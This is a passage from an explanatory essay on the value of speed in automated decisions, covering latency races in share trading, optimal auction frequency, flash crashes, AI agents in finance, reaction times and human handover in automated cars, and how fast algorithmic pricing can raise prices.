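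Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The 100 largest stocks averaged 537 races each per day, about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, but small random delays in the exchange's computers let it through first.

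An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost the winner money within a second. But with 537 races a day in each of 100 stocks, the total came to more than £100,000 a day. Races made up about 22 percent of all trading in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as one race. It also assumes that races elsewhere resemble London's, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

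Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made 87 percent of the losing attempts. They took about 80 percent of the offers that changed hands in races but had posted only about 42 percent of them, and much of their profit therefore came from slower participants. The real market is more lopsided than the worked example, in which any of the five firms could be the market maker and all were equally likely to win.

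An individual investor would hardly notice the cost. Race profits equal about 0.0053 percent of all trading outside races, so someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000. The cost is more significant relative to other trading costs. Investors in the sample paid a spread of a little over 0.03 percent, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce this by 17 percent.

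### Did investors gain from automation?

The best evidence suggests that computer trading made large companies' shares cheaper to trade. It comes from a change that the NYSE made in 2003. Until then, a specialist had to update each stock's displayed price by hand. The exchange began updating prices automatically whenever its list of orders changed, and it switched stocks to the new system in stages. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the switch to separate the effect of the programs from other changes in the market. They could do this because the exchange's timetable determined when a stock switched, rather than the amount of computer trading in it. After the switch, programs received quicker feedback and sent more messages. Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed, both the advertised ones and those that investors actually paid.

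Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, which is consistent with their prices staying out of date for less time. When a person types in each new price, an old offer can stand for seconds, and anyone who has seen the news can take advantage of it. A market maker whose program withdraws the offer at once can afford to charge everyone less.

The same argument does not justify the later race for microseconds, because a market maker gains protection only by becoming faster relative to its opponents. A program that reacts in half a second is well protected against people who take five seconds, but hardly at all against programs that take a millisecond. In the model, once every firm has the same equipment, further improvements do not change the spread.

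The history of trading costs roughly fits this. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. Over the following years, the leading firms went from competing over milliseconds to competing over microseconds and even billionths of a second, and costs fell much less. The timing is only suggestive, since costs may have fallen less because they were already low, and both Hendershott and colleagues' experiment and the London data describe markets that have since changed. Still, it is hard to find a benefit to investors from the later gains in speed that compares with the benefit of automating price updates.

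### How often should a market trade?

A race rewards low latency, but whether a market should also let people trade as often as possible is a separate question. Du and Zhu (2016) answer it in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* with a model in which trading takes place in auctions at fixed intervals. Shorter intervals let traders respond sooner to news, but also make them more cautious. Someone who wants to sell a large holding knows that offering it all at once will push the price down, so if another auction follows a second later, she offers only a little now and keeps the rest. Du and Zhu prove that the extra auctions do not make up for this caution. After a piece of news, more frequent auctions make shares move more slowly overall to the people who value them most.

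The best frequency therefore depends on when news arrives. If all of it came at nine every morning, and traders started out in the same position, the market should hold a single auction a day, at nine. More auctions would bring no faster response to news and would encourage people to hold back. If news can come at any time, waiting for the next auction has a cost, and the market should trade more often than news arrives. In that case, the best number of auctions per hour is always higher than

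(nα/2 − 1/3) × μ

where n is the number of traders, μ is the average number of pieces of news per hour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as traders have more reason to fear that others know something they don't. Du and Zhu's calculations show that the true optimum is very close to this lower limit.

Suppose news about a small company arrives every ten minutes on average, so μ is 6, and α is close to 1. With ten traders, the formula gives 28 auctions an hour, or one about every two minutes. With 1,000 traders, it gives about 3,000 an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. More traders make it easier to sell without moving the price, so frequent trading does less harm.

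Du and Zhu also estimated the best auction frequency for four heavily traded American futures contracts and 146 stocks. For the futures and the more active half of the stocks, it ranged from a few auctions a second to a few thousand. For shares in small companies with little news, it was closer to one auction every few seconds or minutes. They warn that only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Even so, these small companies' shares would probably trade better in a slower market, while heavily traded shares might not.

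At a few thousand auctions a second, auctions would be a few tenths of a millisecond apart, whereas London's races were typically decided by less than a hundredth of a millisecond. So even the markets that benefit most from frequent trading seem to have little use for the tiny speed advantages that traders compete over. Du and Zhu also don't count the money that firms spend on being fast, and including it would strengthen the case for a slower market.

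### When patience pays

A fast program can also trade badly. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020), in *Speed Traps*, tested this in a laboratory at Wuhan University, where 746 students traded imaginary goods for real money, many of them in markets that included trading programs. Each program adjusted its expected price whenever an offer was accepted or refused. The fast version acted about once a second and the slow version about once every five seconds. Both followed the same rules, so the comparison isolated the effect of speed.

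In markets with three students and three programs on each side, the fast programs captured 50 percent of the possible gains from trade and the students 49 percent. When the programs were slow, the students captured 51 percent and the programs 47. Speed gave the programs a small advantage, which came entirely from buying. As sellers, the students did better than the fast programs even in these balanced markets.

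The results changed when all the programs were on one side of the market and all the people on the other, or when there were only one or two sellers. In these markets, the students and the slow programs generally outperformed the fast programs. Sellers in some of them could gain a lot by waiting for a higher price. Under full competition, the sellers should have earned a total of about 1,060 points at a price of 260, while a single seller who held out for 305 could have earned 1,870. The fast programs may have done worse because a program that revises its expectations every second has more opportunities to settle for a lower price, although Peng and colleagues' design does not establish this.

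These were very simple programs, and an AI agent that understood its bargaining position might know when to hold out. But the experiment is relevant to any firm that automates negotiation. The only supplier of a part has little to gain from answering each request within a second, and may lose money if its agent offers a discount after every refusal.

### Crashes at machine speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American financial markets fell sharply and recovered within about 20 minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. The SEC told a meeting of market experts the following month that the markets had failed in their essential function of finding prices during those 20 minutes. It called the speed and scope of the fall and recovery unprecedented. The quick recovery suggests that bad economic news did not cause the fall, because such news would probably have kept prices down for longer.

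More such crashes have followed. The market for American government bonds had a flash crash on 15 October 2014. Peng and colleagues describe repeated crashes in the Japanese yen, which press reports blamed partly on a shortage of buyers and sellers during Japanese holidays. They also cite a laboratory study in which such crashes occurred mainly in markets with automated traders. None of this shows that speed alone causes crashes, since the programs traded quickly on most other days without one.

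The formula for the spread suggests why a fast market could become fragile in a panic. If the fund's value starts to jump 90 times a day instead of ten, and investors still trade 90 times, the market maker has to charge 5 cents a share on each side instead of 1 cent to cover its losses on stale prices. If it can't predict how large the next jump will be, it may stop quoting altogether. Selling is therefore most expensive just when many people most want to sell. Market makers on a trading floor also faced this problem, but a program can withdraw its offers in every stock at once.

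The model does not explain why prices would rebound. One plausible explanation is that programs sell within milliseconds, while investors who might recognise a bargain need several minutes to check that nothing terrible has happened, so the price can fall a long way before their buying raises it again. On this account, the danger comes from having fast and slow decision-makers in the same market, and it would shrink if the buyers were as fast as the sellers. Fast buyers would bring a different risk, however, because their programs might all wait.

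Exchanges can also slow down when trading is busiest. The computer that matches orders processes the messages for each stock one at a time, so a sudden burst creates a queue. If each message took a microsecond, a million messages arriving together would take a full second to clear, and traders would end up acting on prices that were a second old. Trading programs normally get a reply in far less than a millisecond. Aquilina and colleagues note that such backlogs may have contributed to the bond market's crash in 2014.

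### AI agents enter the market

The programs in these episodes follow fairly narrow rules. An AI agent could take on much more of an investment firm's work. After a central bank's announcement, for instance, it might read the statement, work out which holdings are exposed, draft trades, check them against the firm's risk limits and place the orders. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) considers this wider scope the main difference between AI agents and earlier trading software. Banks and funds are already trying AI systems for research, document analysis and detecting unusual transactions. Gong writes that autonomous trading is moving from prototypes to early use.

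Agents that reason through text are unlikely to win races decided in microseconds, where the leading firms have moved parts of their programs from software into specialised hardware. They should have a greater effect on the speed of work that still takes an analyst hours or days. This matters for stability because slow human judgement helps spread investors' decisions over time. Twenty fund managers who read the same report may disagree about it, and those who agree will act on different days.

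Gong summarises warnings from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries; the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system; and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The three bodies are concerned that many firms will depend on the same few AI suppliers, that similar models will behave in similar ways, and that machine decisions will spread through markets too quickly. Suppose, for example, that each of 20 funds has a 10 percent chance of selling a certain bond on any given day. If the funds decide independently, ten or more of them will sell on the same day about once in 140,000 days, but if they all follow the same model, all 20 will sell together on one day in ten.

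Shared judgement would be a problem at any speed, but faster decisions make it worse by removing the time in which some investors could see the price falling and reconsider. In Gong's framework, the effect of AI on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how much they differ, how directly their conclusions lead to trades, and how well supervisors can see what they are doing. Identical models could therefore make a market more dangerous than varied ones would, even if the identical models were more intelligent.

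These are arguments rather than findings. Gong's paper is mostly conceptual, and its one empirical exercise, on how markets repriced companies after announcements about what AI agents could do, provides little evidence of how the agents themselves would trade. Gong expects that in the near future firms will use agents mainly as supervised assistants, or let them carry out trades within strict limits. People would then still set the pace of the larger decisions. It is less clear how long firms would accept this if a competitor profited from removing the supervisor, since trading firms have readily paid for much smaller advantages in speed.

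### Why trading is unusual

Few other markets reward a lead of a microsecond, because few have so many features that suit machines. Every share of a given type in a company is identical, so a program doesn't have to inspect what it buys. The exchange publishes prices continuously to everyone who pays for them. An offer is binding as soon as it appears, and the first trader to accept it gets the shares. The seller can't ask who is buying or reconsider. Nobody has to make or ship anything. Some steps in trading are still slower, though. The Chicago exchange's clearing house, which handles the payments, transfers gains and losses between futures traders only once a night.

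Unlike a trading firm, a furniture maker would hardly ever win an order by answering a few milliseconds before a rival. Its AI agent could accept an order for 200 desks in a millisecond, but the factory might still need six weeks to build them. The buyer would want to know whether the wood was sound and whether the firm usually delivered on time. If the price of wood rose during negotiations, the agent could revise its quote before the old one became binding.

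Some ordinary sales resemble trading on an exchange. When a concert promoter sells a limited number of tickets at a fixed price to whoever clicks first, a reseller with fast software has the same advantage as a high-frequency trader. The promoter creates that advantage by choosing to serve customers in order of arrival. If the promoter accepted requests for a whole day and then drew names at random, faster software would not improve the reseller's chances.

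## What does automated driving show about faster reactions?

A share trader has to react faster than other traders, but a driver only has to stop in time, so a quick reaction helps her just as much when every other driver is equally quick. Automated cars therefore show how useful speed is without competition, and what happens when a fast machine has to wait for a person.

### From sensor to brake

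An automated car makes decisions in a repeating cycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes how an Uber test car did this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect the objects around the car. Software classifies each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
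2. The software predicts where each object will go, based on its class and its previous positions.
3. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, the software changes the car's planned speed or direction.
4. The car steers, accelerates or brakes to follow the plan.

The car's log contains changes only a tenth of a second apart, so the software's decision frequency was apparently about ten revisions a second or more, though its latency may span many of those cycles.

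People usually take longer to react than automated driving systems. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, includes a model of a competent, attentive driver. When the car ahead brakes hard, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and then 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes need a further 0.6 seconds to reach full force. The car travels about as far as it would if full braking had begun after 1.45 seconds.

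Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that human drivers' reaction times depend on the situation, including how quickly the other vehicle approaches. It can also be unclear when to start timing a reaction, a problem that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes too. If a car edges out of a side road, for example, the hazard might begin when the car first moves or when it crosses the line.

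Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. Their model driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Its response time runs from the first surprising sign and is longer when the evidence builds up slowly. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates more of the process. The simulated driver sees only how large another car appears and how fast it seems to grow, so she can miss a small difference in speed at a distance. She keeps to her plan until enough surprise has accumulated, then chooses a new one, and needs 0.2 seconds to move her foot between pedals. In one run, with two cars 1.5 seconds apart at 54 kilometres an hour, she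 took 0.6 seconds just to perceive that the car in front was braking. Waymo (2026) now uses this approach in a successor to NIEON that also models how a careful driver avoids getting into danger.

People therefore spend much of their reaction time gathering evidence. Better sensors can shorten this stage, but a machine also needs enough evidence to tell a real hazard from a false alarm.

### How much distance does a fast reaction save?

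Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. If v is its speed, t the reaction time and b the braking rate, it stops after

vt + v²/(2b)

The left-hand term is the distance the car covers before the brakes come on, and the right-hand term is the distance it covers while braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car stops in 45 + 60 = 105 metres. With an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it stops in 6 + 60 = 66 metres. The reaction time falls by 87 percent but the stopping distance by only 37 percent, because the braking distance is still 60 metres. An instant reaction would save only another 6 metres.

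Still, the 39 metres could matter a great deal. If a fallen load blocks the road 70 metres ahead, the car that reacts faster stops just short of it, while the other hits it at about 82 kilometres an hour. But the slower-reacting driver could have stopped in the same distance by travelling at 80 kilometres an hour instead of 108.

Many business processes have a similar fixed part, like the six weeks that the furniture maker's factory needs to build its desks.

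### Do fast reactions explain the safety record?

Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers in the published comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems, summarises two of them. Kusano and colleagues found that over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below. A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at junctions.

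Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The differences were 86 and 90 percent when Waymo was compared with recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance.

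These studies cover one company in a few cities, and only part of the 170.7 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by the end of 2025. They also don't isolate the effect of reaction speed. A Waymo car never drives drunk or looks at a phone, and its software isn't designed to break the speed limit, so a lower crash rate reflects these differences as well as any faster reactions.

Together, the two insurance comparisons imply that recent human-driven models had roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than average. Modern driver assistance often includes automatic emergency braking, so many of these cars could already brake without waiting for the driver. Even so, most of Waymo's advantage remained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimates rest on rounded percentages and people with newer cars may drive differently.

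Scanlon and colleagues' simulations separate fast reactions from earlier caution more directly. Engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the 52 drivers whose surprising action had started a crash. When it replaced the 39 drivers who had to respond to someone else's action, it avoided 32 collisions (82 percent).

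In 20 of these 32 cases, the software never needed an emergency manoeuvre. It might, for instance, have slowed when another car began to edge into a junction. In another 16 cases it had to brake or swerve hard, and it avoided a collision in 12 of them. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and a faster reaction could not have helped. Rear-end collisions of this kind are common for automated cars. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car.

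In the same 16 emergencies, starting at the same speed and position as Waymo's software, NIEON avoided ten collisions. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON by 84 percent. The sample is small, and Waymo was testing its own product. But on this evidence, reacting better than a fully attentive person prevented two additional crashes, far fewer than caution did. Constant attention probably gives the software a larger advantage over real drivers than reacting faster than any person could. AI agents in a business might similarly help more by noticing every late delivery than by responding to one within a second.

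### Handing control back to a person

When an automated car depends on a person as a backup, the person's reaction time matters again. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary, so she was a human on the loop. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

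| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause before any emergency response |
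| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out where she was going. It also had no category for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Despite its high decision frequency, it had a long latency, taking 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency because it repeatedly misclassified her and mispredicted her path. The car was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her and could have stopped in less than half that distance, even within Uber's braking limits. Running the same faulty cycle more often would probably not have saved her.

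Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to recognise the danger during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the attentive driver in the UN regulation needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a risk.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency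 to pay less attention to a system that usually works.

Uber's system also automatically disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. A simple automatic brake might therefore have been a better backup than a person who had to notice the danger.

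The United Nations regulation assigns the work differently. If a collision is imminent, the car itself has to brake or swerve. The car asks the driver to take over for other reasons, such as an approaching motorway exit, bad weather or missing lane markings. The handover works as follows:

1. The car signals that the driver should take control and continues driving. It also shuts down any films or games on its built-in screens.
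2. If she doesn't respond, the car makes the warning more urgent within four seconds.
3. If she still hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

If a fault is severe, the car may begin stopping immediately, without waiting for the driver. Otherwise, a car travelling at 30 metres a second could cover 300 metres while waiting for the driver and another 112 metres while stopping. Relying on the driver as a backup is safe only because the car can manage without her for at least ten seconds.

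The car must also check that the driver is available. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the previous 30 seconds. If it finds fewer than two, it gives a warning, and within another 15 seconds it prompts her to take over. These checks can show that she is awake and in her seat, but not that she understands what is happening on the road.

### When many cars ask for help at once

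A driverless taxi has no human driver to take over. With remote assistance, the car sends a question to a person elsewhere, who gives advice while the car's software continues to control the steering and brakes. One person can help many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars had stopped mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but the power cut caused a surge of these requests and a backlog, and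 some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send five a minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time. During a power cut the cars send 30 a minute, and the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes for an assistant. Once requests return to normal, the assistants need about another 13 minutes to clear the queue.

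The assistants in this example work as quickly during the power cut as before it, but the power cut leaves many cars needing help at once, much as 20 investment funds with the same model might all sell on the same day. A manager who reviews exceptions for a firm's AI agents could face a similar surge.

Waymo suspended its service in the area, had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in groups. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. An update would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively.

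If such an update halved the requests in the example to 15 a minute, the assistants could keep up. But people would then check fewer decisions in the conditions that had seemed to justify a check. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cause more requests than a power cut, and good answers would matter more.

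### Where the comparison with business breaks down

A driver gains little by reacting faster than other drivers. Drivers mostly share the goal of arriving without hitting each other, and one car's shorter stopping distance generally makes the road safer for everyone. Firms competing for the same customers, however, may gain by acting faster than their rivals, which would give each firm a reason to remove any human check that slows it down.

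Traffic rules also make other road users easier to predict. Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver assumes that an oncoming car will stay in its lane unless there is evidence that it won't. Without this assumption, the simulated driver would keep taking evasive action needlessly. A firm, by contrast, can't count on a rival to keep its prices unchanged, and the rival may want to surprise it.

Some of the rules require automated cars to allow for human reaction times. Under the UN regulation, a car that changes lanes must not force a driver behind it to brake hard. The car generally has to assume that the driver will need 1.4 seconds to react once it starts to cross the line, or 0.4 seconds if the driver has already been able to see it moving sideways for a second. Firms, by contrast, rarely have to give competitors time to respond to a price cut.

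A car can also usually stop. Stationary cars added to the traffic jams in San Francisco, but a single car that pulls over normally puts its passengers in little danger. Some business decisions have a similar safe default. An agent that is unsure about a refund can leave it until a person arrives in the morning, and a shop can keep yesterday's price for another hour. But if an agent has promised a factory a delivery by noon and its usual supplier cancels at eleven, doing nothing will stop the factory's production line.

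## Does faster pricing make competition fiercer or weaker?

Most of the theory and the limited field evidence suggest that faster pricing weakens competition and leads to higher prices. A shop usually cuts its price to win customers from its rivals, and it will win very few if they match the cut within minutes. If every shop expects this, none has much reason to cut first. Much depends, though, on whether some firms are faster than others and how well they can see each other's prices.

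### Five retailers with different schedules

Many online retailers use pricing algorithms, programs that set prices by rule or by learning, often in response to rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that these programs let some retailers change prices much more often than others. They collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They call the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

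| Retailer | When it can change prices | Share of products repriced on an average day | Price of the same product compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | 37% | – |
| B | Within an hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2.4% | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. When D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A made about 0.8 more changes to the same product over the next three days than its average of 5.7, and B made about 0.3 more than its average of 0.9. But they took roughly two to three days to react, perhaps because they needed time to collect and process rivals' prices. A and B could therefore make decisions every hour and still have a latency of days.

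The price gaps don't isolate the effect of speed, because a retailer with slower software may also have higher costs or customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay compared packs of different sizes to look for differences in shipping and distribution costs. They concluded that these costs were not the main cause, but they could not rule out differences in demand. In a model they fitted to the data, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowered consumers' overall benefit from buying by 4 percent, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices at the same time.

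### Why a slow shop would charge more

Brown and MacKay's explanation works even if nobody colludes. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges p when its rival charges r sells

1 − p + r/2

where prices are in hundreds of dollars and sales are in thousands a week. A shop's most profitable reply to a price of r is 1/2 + r/4. If both shops set their prices at the same moment, each price is the best reply to the other only when both are 0.667, or $66.67. Each shop then earns $44,444 a week.

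Now suppose that one shop can change its price at any moment, while the other can do so only on Sundays. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price by $1, the fast shop will find it profitable to raise its own by 25 cents. The slow shop loses ten sales from its $1 increase but gets about one back when the fast shop follows. Because of this reply, it loses slightly fewer sales by raising its price and gains slightly fewer by cutting it. Once the slow shop allows for the reply, its sales at price p are 1.25 − 0.875p, and its most profitable price is 0.714. The fast shop replies with 0.679.

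| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's weekly profit | Fast shop's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | $66.67 | $66.67 | $44,444 | $44,444 |
| The fast shop replies to the slow one | $71.43 | $67.86 | $44,643 | $46,046 |
| Both maximise their joint profit | $100 | $100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Customers of both shops pay more than they would if the shops were equally fast. The fast shop still charges less than the slow one, as the fast retailers did in the allergy data, so it might easily look like the one keeping prices down. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* makes the same point with a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival gains little from cutting its own price, so the retailer might end up charging $17 and the rival $20, when both would otherwise have charged $15.

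In Brown and MacKay's model, if customers arrive evenly through the week, a fast shop that reprices once a day produces about 85 percent of the price increase that instant repricing would. The slow shop gives some weight to the sales it makes before the fast shop can reply, so it charges less when replies take longer. It charges $70.71 if the fast shop reprices daily, $71.40 if hourly and $71.43 if instantly.

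If the slow shop bought equally fast software, and both shops chose their prices afresh each time, both prices would return to $66.67. The slow shop's profit would fall by about $200 a week and the fast shop's by about $1,600. The slow shop would therefore rather stay slow even if faster software were free, whereas in share trading a firm that falls behind has a strong reason to catch up. In their own example, Brown and MacKay calculate that one of two equally fast firms would give up as much as 8 percent of its profit to become slower.

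This model leaves out the ordinary benefits of speed. Its demand and costs don't change, so a shop never loses money because its price is out of date. In a volatile market, frequent repricing could easily be worth more to the slow shop than the $200 a week it gains from staying slow.

### Rules that keep prices high

Equal speed doesn't restore competitive prices if both firms follow fixed rules. A firm may run its pricing program every few minutes but rewrite it only once every few months. In the meantime, its rival can predict how it will respond.

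Suppose both shops in the example have very fast programs, and each program sets its price at $40 plus half of the other shop's price. Both prices settle at $80, because $40 plus half of $80 is $80, and each shop earns $48,000 a week. If one shop cuts its price to $70, the other's program lowers its price to $75, and the first shop's profit falls to $47,250. Raising its price to $90 would reduce its profit to the same amount. Neither shop can earn more by changing its price or rule while the other keeps its program. The rule contains no threat of a price war and doesn't refer to past behaviour, so a regulator who read the code might find nothing suspicious.

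Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules of this kind can support a very wide range of prices, including some below the competitive level, so the theory doesn't predict $80 or any other particular price. In simulations where firms tried different rules and kept those that increased their profits, prices usually ended up above the competitive level.

Pricing rules can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay mention an Amazon seller that priced a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $50, this would take about 55 rounds.

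A firm that combines speed with a lasting rule can raise prices even further without any cooperation from its rival. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, call the result a coercive equilibrium. In the example, the fast shop could run a program that instantly charges $97 if the slow shop charges $106, and otherwise undercuts it at whatever price earns the fast shop the most. The slow shop earns $45,050 by charging $106 and at most $44,643 at any other price, so it charges $106 even if it cares only about this week's profit.

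The fast shop then earns $54,320, more than the $50,000 it would earn if the two shops maximised their joint profit. Customers pay $100.88 on average, slightly more than they would pay under full collusion. But once the slow shop has set its price at $106, the fast shop could earn about $58,500 by cutting its price to $76.50. If the slow shop expected this, it would not charge $106. The result therefore depends on the fast shop's commitment not to change its program, as well as on its speed.

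The slow firm may not need to understand the rule. Brown and MacKay also simulate a rival that learns which prices are most profitable, and its prices quickly approach the coercive level. There is little direct evidence of such behaviour in real markets. The 2025 paper cites research by Byrne and colleagues on a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and respond to rivals' prices. They found that differences in pricing frequency increased prices. This supports the broader argument about unequal speeds, but not the claim about coercion.

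### Quick replies and collusion

Firms collude when they keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. They may do this without communicating. Fast pricing can help them collude by reducing what a firm gains from undercutting the others. If a shop matches a price cut within seconds, the rival that cut first gains at most a few cents, so it has little reason to cut.

A standard calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose n equal firms sell identical goods and share the profit that a monopolist would earn. One firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less, but after T years the others respond, and competition then eliminates everyone's profit for good. If each year's money counts for 10 percent less than the previous year's, the cheat collects a fraction 1 − 0.9^T of the total value of the monopoly profit. A firm that doesn't cheat collects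 1/n of the total. Collusion can hold as long as

1/n ≥ 1 − 0.9^T

The limit is ten firms if the others take a year to respond, 114 if they take a month, and more than 3,400 if they take a day.

Thousands of firms are unlikely to collude, even though the formula shows that none of them would gain by undercutting a shared high price. The formula doesn't show how they would all reach that price, and it assumes that every firm notices a cut and joins in the punishment. T is the time a firm takes to respond to a rival's cut, so repricing every second won't deter cuts if the firm checks its rivals only once a month.

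Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper treats it as well known that frequent pricing makes collusion easier when firms can monitor each other perfectly. In many business markets, though, sellers negotiate prices privately and have to infer a rival's discount from their own sales. Suppose a supplier sells 100 units on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20, and a rival's secret discount would reduce the average to 90. The supplier wants to start a price war by mistake only about once a year. It could check its sales in one of two ways:

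- If it judges each day separately, it can react only when sales fall below about 44 units. It then has a 29 percent chance of detecting the discount within 30 days.
- If it judges each 30-day total, it can react when sales fall below about 2,850 units, compared with a normal total of 3,000. It then has a 91 percent chance of detecting the discount at the end of the first full period.

A program could add up the daily figures before reaching a conclusion, but it would then have to wait for evidence, just as a person would. Speed therefore helps collusion most where firms can see each other's prices directly, as in online shops and at petrol stations.

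### German petrol stations

German law requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so each station can see what its rivals charge. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study the spread of pricing software from 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of the paper's authors explain the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the following changed sharply within four weeks of each other:

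- the number of price changes it made each day
- how quickly it responded to competitors' prices
- its response to changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available. Stations that chose the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins (the retail price minus the cost of the fuel). To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so.

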